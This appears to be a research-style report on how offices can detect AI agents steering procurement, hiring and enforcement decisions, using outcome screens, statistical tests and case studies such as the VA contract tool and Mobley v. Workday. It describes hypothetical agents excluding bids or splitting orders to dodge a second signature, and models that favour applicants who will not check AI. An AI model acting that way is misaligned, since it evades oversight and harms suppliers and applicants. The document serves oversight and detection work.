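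The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, that it has no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It said that accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. It also said that IPIC does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application, and that the department checks a random sample of data or rules each year.

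The Commissioner accepted the department's description of the tool, but he did not assess how carefully officials review the recommendations. He was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents, and he ruled that it could. Computer Weekly reported that Privacy International later filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO, in August 2025, claiming that IPIC and a second tool breach privacy law.

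The department's answer deals with pressure from targets, but rejecting still requires an explanation that accepting does not. The casework entry makes accepting slower too, which may offset some of the difference. An office could test whether its form discourages objections by asking officials, in a random half of cases, for one sentence of explanation whether they accept or reject. If they rejected 8% of recommendations in that half and 4% in the other, chance would be an unlikely explanation after six months at 200 cases a month.

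The acceptance rate would still leave out part of IPIC's effect. The tool lists cases in order of priority, so officials may never reach one near the bottom, and the log would not record that as a rejection.

### Approval of AI agents, and gaming the measures

In *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an August 2026 opinion article in TechRadar, Markus Nispel of the network equipment company Extreme Networks argues that approval can become a ritual once a system has proved reliable. He gives hypothetical examples but no data on what reviewers did. He also cites research in which 57% of IT leaders expected to remove humans from the loop within a year. If they do, the approval step will disappear, along with the indicators that depend on it.

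Where the approval step remains, managers may be tempted to turn these measures into targets. If officials must spend at least two minutes on each memo, they can leave it open while they answer email. If they must open every bid, they can click through the files without reading them. A minimum override rate would be worse, because officials could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

Some of this gaming would be visible in the logs. Reading time normally varies with the length of the memo, so a cluster of approvals just after the two-minute mark would be suspicious. The office can reduce the temptation by using the figures to review the process and keeping them out of individual appraisals. It should also look at several measures together, since two minutes on a memo is weak evidence of a careful review if the official opened no bids.

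### Inattention is not steering

These measures can show that nobody is checking the agent, but an unchecked agent may be doing exactly what the office wants. Light review can also be sensible. If the agent makes one error in 200 cases and a proper review takes ten minutes, officials would spend more than 33 hours a month looking for that error. The office head might reasonably tell them to examine 20 cases closely and sign the rest.

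When officials don't review bids carefully, the agent could influence awards without anyone noticing. To learn which suppliers the awards are shifting toward, the office has to combine the review logs with the award results. Suppose the software assigns cases to officials at random, and the long-standing supplier wins 26% of the awards signed by officials who rarely open the bids, but only 20% of those signed by officials who usually do. A gap of that size could easily be chance in one month, with 100 awards in each group, but almost certainly not over a year, with 1,200 in each.

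The gap would suggest that closer reading leads officials to reject some of the agent's recommendations for this supplier. It would not prove that they are right, because the careful readers might dislike the supplier. To find out, someone would have to reread the bids in the cases where officials overruled the agent.

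## Outcome patterns in procurement

An office can compare careful officials with hurried ones only if it has a record of who opened which bids. Many offices have only award data, which show who bid, who won, at what price and when. Corruption investigators often use such data because a buyer who takes bribes seldom leaves written proof but has to keep sending contracts to the same firm. *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023) describes the aim of this kind of corruption as directing contracts "secretly and repeatedly" to a preferred bidder. An AI agent that favours a supplier could produce a similar pattern of awards without any bribe.

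### How investigators find corruption in contract records

Investigators run statistical tests called screens over many decisions to pick out those worth a closer look. One common screen counts the contracts that attracted a single bidder. According to *Corruption Risk in Contracting Markets* (2019), between 2008 and 2016 such contracts made up less than 10% of the total in some European countries and more than 30% in others. Countries with higher rates also tended to score worse on survey-based measures of corruption and quality of government, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.72.

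A single bid proves little about any one contract, since there may be only one firm that makes the product. *Detecting corruption in single-bidder auctions via positive-unlabelled learning* (2021) tries to separate corruption from monopoly in a set of Russian auctions, 48% of which had one bidder, because regulators can act much faster on corruption than on monopoly.

Weak signs are more useful in combination. Fazekas, Toth and King (2013) built a composite Corruption Risk Index from Hungarian contracts. *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns* (2018) uses a later version that averages eight indicators for each contract, so a contract that fully shows three and none of the others scores 0.375. Public bodies that issued high-risk contracts were more likely to award contracts to new companies after a change of government. This suggests that the index detects political favouritism,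 since a new government would favour different companies.

Other screens flag possible attempts to exclude rivals or avoid scrutiny. A buyer can write a specification that only one firm meets, or announce a contract five days before the bid deadline, having told a favoured firm about it a month earlier. If orders above $50,000 need a second signature, a cluster of orders at $49,500 is suspicious. A favoured firm can also bid low to win, then recover the money through contract changes that add work.

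### Screens for bid-rigging

Suppliers can also cheat the buyer by agreeing among themselves who will win a contract. The OECD background note *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) divides screens for this collusion into two groups. Structural screens identify markets where collusion would be easy, such as those with few competitors and identical products. Behavioural screens detect signs that it is happening, including stable market shares, identical prices and winners that repeatedly subcontract work to the losers.

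Low variation among bids is another sign. In a note for the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022), the Swiss competition authority reported that bid-rigging first reduces the variance of the bids. It measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Bids of 100, 102 and 104 have a coefficient of about 2%, compared with about 13% for bids of 100, 115 and 130.

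Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Public procurement cartels*, tested many such screens together on 73 proven cartels in seven European countries. They compared each cartel's contracts with contracts from the same market after authorities broke up the cartel. Their best model distinguished the two with 70–84% accuracy, but accuracy was well over 90% when they trained and tested it on a single cartel. No single indicator worked well across the cases, partly because some cartels reduce the number of bidders and others add fake ones. Many countries also don't systematically record the prices of losing bids.

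Nobody can yet calculate how accurately a model detects AI steering, because there is no equivalent list of proven cases to train and test it on. Even for cartels, screens rarely provide sufficient proof of a breach, according to the OECD note. Authorities mostly use them to decide what to investigate.

### Which screens would catch an AI agent

Screens that depend on a human motive, such as steering contracts to a relative's construction company, are much less useful against an AI agent, but screens that measure results should still work, whatever caused those results.

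| Screen | Why a corrupt buyer or supplier causes it | Use against an AI agent that favours a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | Removes competition | Good, if the office counts bids received as well as bids the agent filed |
| Few suppliers win most awards | Sends money to the favourite | Good |
| Contract changes that add work | Lets the favourite bid low and recover the money later | Good, if the agent handles changes |
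| Specification that fits one bidder | Excludes rivals | Fair, if the agent drafts specifications |
| Values just under an approval threshold | Avoids a second signature | Fair, if the agent sets order sizes |
| Short bidding window | Helps a supplier that had advance warning | Weak, unless the agent sets deadlines |
| Low variation among bids | Suppliers have agreed their prices | Weak, because suppliers set prices before the agent sees them |
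| Family ties, shared addresses, unexplained wealth | Shows who benefits | None, unless a person is directing the agent |

The ratings are judgements that depend on what the agent does. An agent that drafts specifications from the current supplier's catalogue could exclude every rival by accident. An agent instructed to finish quickly might split a large order into two small ones to avoid waiting a week for a second signature. The purchasing office's agent only collects bids, scores them and writes memos, so the office should start with the single-bidder and concentration screens.

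A contract can appear to have a single bidder only because the agent failed to file the other bids, so an office that uses the single-bidder screen should also compare the number of bids received with the number the agent scored. A growing gap could mean that bids are getting worse or that the agent has started to exclude sound ones.

### Measuring supplier concentration

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, it is close to zero when very many small suppliers split the awards and reaches 10,000 when one supplier wins them all. Suppose five suppliers share the office's 200 monthly awards, and Supplier A, the long-standing one, rises from 40 awards to 52.

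| Supplier | Share before | Squared | Share after | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 400 | 26% | 676 |
| B | 25% | 625 | 22% | 484 |
| C | 20% | 400 | 19% | 361 |
| D | 20% | 400 | 19% | 361 |
| E | 15% | 225 | 14% | 196 |
| Herfindahl index | | 2,050 | | 2,078 |

The index hardly changes, because half of A's gain came from B, the largest supplier. If A and B had exchanged shares, the index would not have changed. It would reach 2,500 if A rose to 40% and the other four suppliers had 15% each, but by then the office would probably have noticed. The index measures how much an office depends on a few suppliers, so it is a poor early warning of a shift from one supplier to another.

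A better measure for this purpose is half the sum of the absolute changes in every supplier's share. Here it is 6 percentage points, so a net 12 of the 200 awards moved to a different supplier. Chance alone would typically produce 5 or 6 points in a single month, but less than 2 points over a year of 2,400 awards, so a lasting 6-point shift would stand out.

### Order and wording

Experiments on AI shopping agents suggest screens that corruption investigators have had no reason to use. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They ran 500 scenarios in each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels. Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure each one's effect on the agent's choice.

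A product's position on the page had a large effect on how often the agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 would have chosen a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner and about five times as often in the middle of the top row. For this model and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. The models favoured different columns. The effect persisted when the agents were told to ignore position and when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

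The wording of product descriptions also affected purchases. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's description in each category, using only its real features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the combinations of category and model showed no statistically significant change, but in one the share rose by 23.6 points.

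These were 2025 models buying toothpaste and staplers for someone who had stated no requirements. A purchasing agent with written criteria has less room for such habits, but newer work suggests they persist. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopper picked the first-listed option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when the products were otherwise similar. A small preference is most likely to decide an award when bids are close.

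The purchasing office can easily check whether the agent favors the first bid it reads by shuffling the bids beforehand and recording their order. With four bids per contract, the first should win about 50 of 200 awards. Chance alone would give it 70 or more only about one time in a thousand. Without shuffling, a high count would be harder to interpret because the most eager suppliers may also bid first.

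### Preference for machine-written offers

An agent may also favour suppliers that use AI to write their bids. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference by asking models to choose between human-written and machine-written descriptions of the same item. The final version of the study covered 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. Five models wrote descriptions of each item, and the same five chose between those and the human ones, seeing each pair in both orders.

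All five models chose the machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. They picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for the human judges. Both descriptions were of the same product, so the models were responding to the writing rather than the product.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed the data and found no clear sign that models prefer their own writing in particular. Across the three kinds of text, models favoured their own descriptions by 1.9 points more than their general preferences would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study could easily have detected an effect of 5 points but not one of 3 or less.

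The purchasing office could therefore choose the wrong supplier even if it used a second company's model to check the first, since both models may favor machine-written text. However, the models in this study are now old, and the study did not test scoring bids against an office's criteria.

The finding is hard to turn into an indicator because software for detecting machine-written text makes mistakes. The office could instead ask bidders whether they used AI, then compare success rates among bids with similar prices and delivery terms. It could also look at suppliers whose writing style changed. If a supplier's bids get longer and smoother in May and it starts winning more contracts on unchanged terms, someone should reread the bids. The supplier may have started answering questions it used to skip, which would justify a higher score.

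### A break on the date of an update

A change of government brought new suppliers into the Hungarian contracts, and a new model could similarly change which suppliers a purchasing agent chooses. While Allouah and colleagues were running their experiments, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, so they repeated some of the tests on the same products. One fitness watch's share fell by 25.1 percentage points, and a different brand of office lamp became the favourite. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row, while the release favoured those in the top row.

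A model can also change while keeping the same name. When the researchers repeated the experiment after about seven weeks, they found no significant drift in Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had developed a stronger preference for the top row. The purchasing office should therefore ask its vendor for the date of every change to the agent, including changes to its instructions.

Switching to another company's model could change prices as well as which bidders win. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that the buyer's share of the total gains ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% with Alibaba's Qwen models and from 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. The model's provider was a more reliable predictor of who gained than its capability was.

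A change in purchasing outcomes that starts on the day an agent is updated is stronger evidence of the agent's influence than a gradual rise, because few market changes would start on the same day. But offices often install software at the start of a financial year, when contracts and budgets also change. If one branch updates in April and another in July, the office can compare them in the months between. A shift in both branches in April would point to the market, while a shift in each branch on the day of its own update would point to the agent.

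### When the new supplier is simply better

A shift in suppliers may just reflect better purchasing decisions. An agent that reads every bid in full could find that a supplier the officials had overlooked offers better value. In the terms used earlier, this would be influence without divergence. An office that treated every change as a warning would lose this benefit.

Bid prices offer a first check on why a supplier is winning more contracts. Suppose supplier A won 40 contracts a month before the office began using the agent, and was the lowest bidder for 30 of them. If it now wins 52 a month and is the lowest bidder for 42, lower bids probably explain the increase. If it is still the lowest bidder for only 30, a rival bid less in all 12 of the extra wins, and the office needs another reason for them.

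That reason may be quality, but the office can't use the agent's quality scores to find out, because those scores are what it is trying to check. Late deliveries, returned goods and complaints from the staff who use the goods are better evidence. They take months to accumulate, so an office that waits for them will sometimes let a bad shift continue. While it waits, the office could ask someone who has not seen the agent's scores to review the 12 awards.

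### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former soldiers, used an AI tool to help decide which contracts to cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the VA could do without them. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) with no experience in government or health care, wrote the first version on his second day in the job. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts.

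The tool gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. From that excerpt, the model had to extract the contract's value and decide whether the work directly supported patient care or whether VA staff could do it. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged contracts for internet services and for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. For the lifts, it recorded every field as "not found", then concluded that the contract met the criteria because there was no evidence of direct clinical support.

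ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that the only corrections for past errors dealt with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. When people complain about only one kind of mistake, an agent can drift toward the opposite mistake.

Officials said people made the decisions. A VA spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each cancellation several times. Lavingia said VA staff had corrected the wrong values, and that the VA ended no contract "without human review". VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Some also said they had only a few hours, or 255 characters, to defend a contract, but they were describing reviews that took place before Lavingia's tool.

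DOGE built the tool to carry out a policy of cutting contracts, and the officials who received its list knew where it came from, so this was not covert steering. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the officials did not tell the public, but whether steering is covert depends on what the responsible officials know.

An outcome screen would still have caught one of the errors. Around 1,100 contracts with the same value would appear as a spike on any chart of contract sizes, and they would add up to more than $37 billion. The correct values were available in a public spending database, so nobody needed to read a contract to find the problem.

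Measuring the tool's influence would have been much harder. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica matched at least two dozen of them to the list. The overlap could be anywhere from about 4% of the cancellations to all of them. Narrowing that range would require complete records of the cancellations and of the contracts the tool had considered. Even Congress had trouble getting a complete record of the cancellations. Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than appeared on the VA's own lists. ProPublica reported that those lists contained significant errors.

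With both records, an analyst could compare cancellation rates for flagged and unflagged contracts of similar size and type. A large gap would suggest that the tool influenced decisions, though officials might have cancelled some of the same contracts without it. A screen would also have shown cuts falling heavily on support services, but that pattern matched the instructions. It would still have taken someone who knew the hospitals to recognise that they needed working ceiling lifts.

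### Purchasing agents and US rules

Some companies let AI agents do more than make recommendations. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use them to negotiate binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Some agents also process purchase orders. Such systems may complete deals without an official signing each one, so outcome screens become more important.

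US government agencies are also using AI to evaluate bids. US Special Operations Command told bidders on one contract that it might use AI to summarise proposals and pick out strengths, weaknesses and risks, PubKGroup reported. Many other solicitations do not disclose such use, according to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026).

As of October 2026, no federal acquisition rule covered how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). That month, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, issued AI terms that were due to take effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, described them as a step ahead of formal rulemaking. But the terms cover buying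 AI, not using it to choose a supplier. Agencies that use AI to choose suppliers must still follow the general rules on source selection in Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

Agencies may not keep the data that a screen needs unless a specific rule requires it. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) quotes a solicitation stating that "any generated report data is not saved" by the AI tool. It also describes a bidder that accused an agency of relying improperly on AI to evaluate proposals, then abandoned the argument, apparently because the bidder lacked the information to support it.

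## Outcome patterns in hiring and enforcement

The same suppliers bid month after month, so contract data can show awards moving from one supplier to another. Most job applicants apply to an employer once, so analysts compare groups of applicants instead.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage such as shortlisting. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, as a sign of possible discrimination.

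| Group | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 200 | 52 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black | 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.73 |

The ratio for Black applicants is too low, but the company should also check whether chance could explain it. The usual test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

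Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined. *z* is about 2.2, above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With the same rates but a quarter as many applicants, *z* would be 1.1 and the company could not rule out chance.

Combining results from many jobs can hide disparities in individual ones. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scored people on how they played online games. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the rule for Black applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests. Black applicants sent about a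 quarter of their applications to those positions.

A low ratio doesn't show that the agent caused the gap, because recruiters may have favoured the same groups before the company used it. The company needs to compare the ratio with those from earlier years, though even that comparison can be misleading. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s from its past admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff had done so, and a comparison with earlier years might have shown no change.

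### Preferences outside the legal categories

The four-fifths rule can reveal steering only if the steering affects groups that someone compares, and employers usually compare the groups that discrimination law protects. Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that an AI system could instead sort people into new classes that do not correlate with any protected characteristic, and that most discrimination laws would not apply.

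Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, tested whether models prefer job applicants with certain attitudes to AI. They rewrote the introductions of 566 real résumés to express different attitudes while keeping the qualifications the same. One version described the applicant as a pragmatic user of AI. Another described someone who knew AI well but insisted on checking its output and leaving decisions to people. All seven models preferred the pragmatic version to the cautious one, by 16 to 81 percentage points (wins minus losses). They also preferred a version that never mentioned AI to the cautious one, by 6 to 62 points.

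An employer that screened with such a model could gradually hire fewer people inclined to check it. Mao and colleagues simulated how attitudes to AI might then affect board decisions, using GPT-4o to play every board member. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards. This is weak evidence about real boards, since the researchers told the model which attitude to adopt. The hiring preference was also small compared with the effect of real differences in qualifications. Still, comparing outcomes by race, sex or age would not reveal it, so the employer would have to look for it deliberately.

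### Models that prefer their own résumés

An applicant's writing style is another trait that discrimination law does not cover, and many applicants now use AI to write. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés written by people before language models were widespread. They had each model they tested write a new opening summary from the rest of each résumé. The model then compared its summary with the applicant's, shown in random order, and chose the stronger.

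After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, the larger models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summaries than human-written ones. GPT-4o, at 82 points, would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The three models that the researchers also compared with human judges tended to choose their own version even when the judges thought the applicant had written the better one.

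The results were less consistent when models compared their own summaries with other models'. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for machine-written text, like the preference models showed for machine-written product descriptions.

To estimate the effect on shortlists, Xu and colleagues gave a model ten résumés and asked for four finalists. Five résumés had summaries written by humans, and the other five were copies with summaries written by the model. Across 24 occupations, the copies were 23% to 60% more likely than the originals to reach the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. At 60%, the copies would take about 2.5 of the four places instead of 2. Real applicants do not compete with copies of themselves, so the effect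 in a company could be smaller or larger.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé reduced the preference from 82 points to 61 in GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 in LLaMA-3.3-70B. Taking a majority vote between the main model and two small models reduced it more, to 30 and 23 points respectively.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, studied what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters. The choice of writing model mattered less once the scorers also saw the candidate's CV, with the most favoured model's average advantage falling from 0.45 to 0.12 on a ten-point scale. It could still change who made the shortlist. In the worst pairing, the stronger candidates used a small model that runs free on a laptop,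 and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because of this mismatch, in addition to about two who would have lost them to random variation in the scores.

Pagan and colleagues argue that employers cannot find this bias by auditing outcomes afterwards, because they don't know which tool each applicant used. Their results suggest that employers could instead check for it using the text of the letters, which they do have. Measurable features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement accounted for almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the identity of the writing model did.

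### An indicator based on writing style

The company could have its screening model write a summary of each applicant from the job titles, dates and certificates in the application. It could then measure how similar each applicant's own summary is to the model's, and test whether similarity predicts selection among equally qualified people. A logistic regression does this:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b* × similarity + *c* × qualifications

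*P* is the probability of being shortlisted, and *a* can differ from job to job. If only qualifications matter, *b* should be close to zero. If *b* is 0.3 per standard deviation of similarity, an applicant with a 30% chance of being shortlisted would have about a 37% chance with a summary one standard deviation closer to the model's style.

A positive *b* may have an innocent cause. People who write clearly may be better at jobs that involve writing, and any qualification the company failed to record could also affect the result. The company can calculate *b* for the years when recruiters screened by hand, to see whether they liked the same style. It can also give the agent several versions of the same application that differ only in presentation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, ran this test on six open-model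 setups and automatically excluded any version that altered the evidence of competence. They found that a model could identify stronger candidates and still change its decisions when the presentation changed.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An applicant whose style suits a screening model badly may apply to many employers that use it. Each employer sees only one rejection, which looks unremarkable. Only someone who can track the applicant across employers can see the pattern, as Bommasani and colleagues could with the pymetrics data.

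Their baseline assumes that each position rejects people independently. If the selection rates at *k* positions are *s*₁ to *s*ₖ, the expected share of people whom all of them reject is

(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

On average, 41.8% of applications received no recommendation from the pymetrics models. At that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would by chance receive no recommendation for any of them, but the actual share was 10%. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation for any of them.

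Some of the excess could reflect weak applicants, who would fail under any sensible system, and the researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections closely matched the independent baseline. The contrast is less striking than it first appears because the invented applications were designed to be about equally attractive, so the experiment included few weak applicants who might fail repeatedly.

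A better test would follow people who applied both to employers sharing a model and to employers using different ones. Suppose a rejection at one employer raises the chance of rejection at another from 42% to 70% when they share a model, but only to 50% when they do not. The same applicants produced both figures, so their quality cannot easily explain the 20-point difference. The test should also compare similar jobs, since employers that buy the same product may be hiring for the same kind of work. A software vendor or a regulator with access to the vendor's data could run this test, but a single employer could not.

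The effect could be very large if everyone used the same model. Suppose ten companies each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If all ten rank them identically, 75% of applicants get no interviews, compared with about 6% if each company ranks them at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated similar markets with real models. The share of applicants shut out rose somewhat when companies used different models from the same developer, and much more when they all used one model.

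*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that companies do not all choose from the same pool, because once one company hires a person, the next has to go further down the list. On this view, a shared model may leave the same number of people without jobs but change who they are. That number would then be a poor indicator, and investigators would need to look at what the excluded people have in common.

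### Mobley v. Workday

A pending American lawsuit shows how hard it can be to get data for even the simplest of these tests. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and got none of them. He alleges that Workday's AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

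Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit over Workday's AI hiring tools. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the wider class actions that the applicants want. Workday described itself as a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored most of the people who joined. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027 and has not ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

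Workday also said the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they had obtained contained no ages. In July 2026 the court found it could not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which sits in separate, password-protected accounts, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. Workday's own bias tests of the skills tool are legally privileged. So if Workday is right about the expert, the litigation has not produced a table of selection rates by age in more than three years. Each employer could make one from its own records if it knows its applicants' ages.

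The company also pointed out that applicants described the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison comes closer to a test of influence, but the accounts come from people who were mostly unsuccessful everywhere, and they don't show whether the features changed the rejection rate for older applicants. An employer could find out by comparing that rate in the months before and after it switched a feature on.

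Mobley's complaint cited rejections that arrived within minutes or overnight as evidence of automated screening, according to JCA's *Hiring Discrimination Lawsuit Claiming Ageism*. A rejection at 2 a.m. suggests that no recruiter read the application, but it does not show that the AI caused the rejection, since a rule the employer wrote, such as requiring a licence, could reject people just as fast. Strydom notes that the court treats such rules as the employer's own, comparing them to a spreadsheet filter.

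### The cut-off test

Unlike job applicants, people usually don't want to be selected by tax auditors, food inspectors or benefit investigators. Many agencies use risk scores to help decide whom to select. When a score has a cut-off, its influence on those decisions can be measured directly.

Suppose a food-safety agency has an agent that scores restaurants from 0 to 100 and recommends an inspection at 70 or above. Officials see the recommendation, read the file and decide. Restaurants that score 69 and 70 are almost the same, so officials who decide from the file should inspect both about equally often. The size of any jump in the inspection rate at 70 shows how much the recommendation itself changes their decisions.

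Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It fits a line on each side of the cut-off, using only nearby cases, and measures the gap where the lines meet it:

*Y* = *a* + *τD* + *b*(*S* − *c*) + *d* × *D*(*S* − *c*) + error

*Y* is 1 if officials inspected and 0 if they did not, *S* is the score, *c* is the cut-off, and *D* is 1 for cases at or above it. The terms with *b* and *d* let the inspection rate rise gradually with the score, and *τ* is the jump at the cut-off.

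| Score | Restaurants | Inspected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66–67 | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| 68–69 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 70–71 | 200 | 124 | 62% |
| 72–73 | 200 | 128 | 64% |

The inspection rate rises by about one percentage point per point of score on each side of the boundary. At the boundary, the lower line reaches 21% and the upper line starts at 61%, a jump of 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 26 to 54. For roughly four in ten restaurants near the boundary, the recommendation decided whether an inspector came. This is influence but not necessarily steering, since the head of the agency may have told officials to follow the recommendation.

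The agent could undermine the comparison by moving cases across the cutoff. If it adds three points to restaurants it wants inspected, those at 70 are no longer like those at 69. The agency should therefore count the cases on each side. If 300 restaurants scored 70–71 and only 100 scored 68–69, the difference would need explaining. The agency should also make sure that nothing else changes at 70, such as the team that handles the file.

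A small jump is only partly reassuring, because officials who can see the score itself may inspect more often as it rises, with no sudden increase, even though the agent is determining most of their choices.

Employers could run the same test on hiring scores. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Bommasani and colleagues did not know whom the employers had interviewed, so they had to assume that employers were very likely to reject the others. Comparing interview rates at 0.49 and 0.51 would have tested that assumption.

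### Risk scores in American courts

Researchers measured how risk scores influence judges well before there were AI agents. *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (Cowgill, 2018) studied bail in Broward County, Florida, where software sorted defendants into low, medium and high risk. Defendants just above a boundary between categories spent longer in jail before trial than very similar defendants just below it.

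In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. In Kentucky, some bail cases came with an explicit recommendation and others did not. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggested that the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame if a person they released later committed a crime. If that is right, officials may follow an agent even when they do not particularly trust its judgement.

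The influence of automated advice can also fade. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores in Virginia led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants, but the judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. So a jump in outcomes measured in an agent's first year may not last into its third year.

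Judges in these studies knew they were seeing a risk score, so the findings are evidence of influence, not steering. The judges may not have known how much difference the score made.

### Hit rates and marginal cases

An agency can also compare hit rates, the share of selected cases that turn out to be violations, across areas. If inspectors find violations in 45% of the restaurants the agent selects in the north of a city and 20% of those it selects in the south, the agent may be selecting southern restaurants on weaker grounds.

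Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001) made this comparison for car searches on a Maryland motorway. Police found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched and 32% of the white drivers, and the economists concluded that the searches did not show racial prejudice. Later researchers pointed out that the average can mislead because it includes obvious cases as well as the borderline ones that bias affects.

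Suppose the agent selects 200 restaurants to inspect in each part of the city. In the north, it picks only those with a 60% chance of a violation. In the south, it picks 100 with a 95% chance and 100 with a 25% chance. Both hit rates are 60%, but the agent is treating the south more harshly, because it would not inspect a northern restaurant with a 25% chance. Different hit rates can also be mistaken for unequal treatment, because an agent that applies exactly the same standard everywhere will have a higher hit rate wherever there are more blatant offenders.

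The remedy is to compare hit rates among borderline cases, those just above the cut-off. If 20% of southern restaurants scoring 70 to 72 have violations and 45% of northern ones do, the same score indicates a lower risk in the south. This comparison needs many more cases overall, because most fall outside that narrow range.

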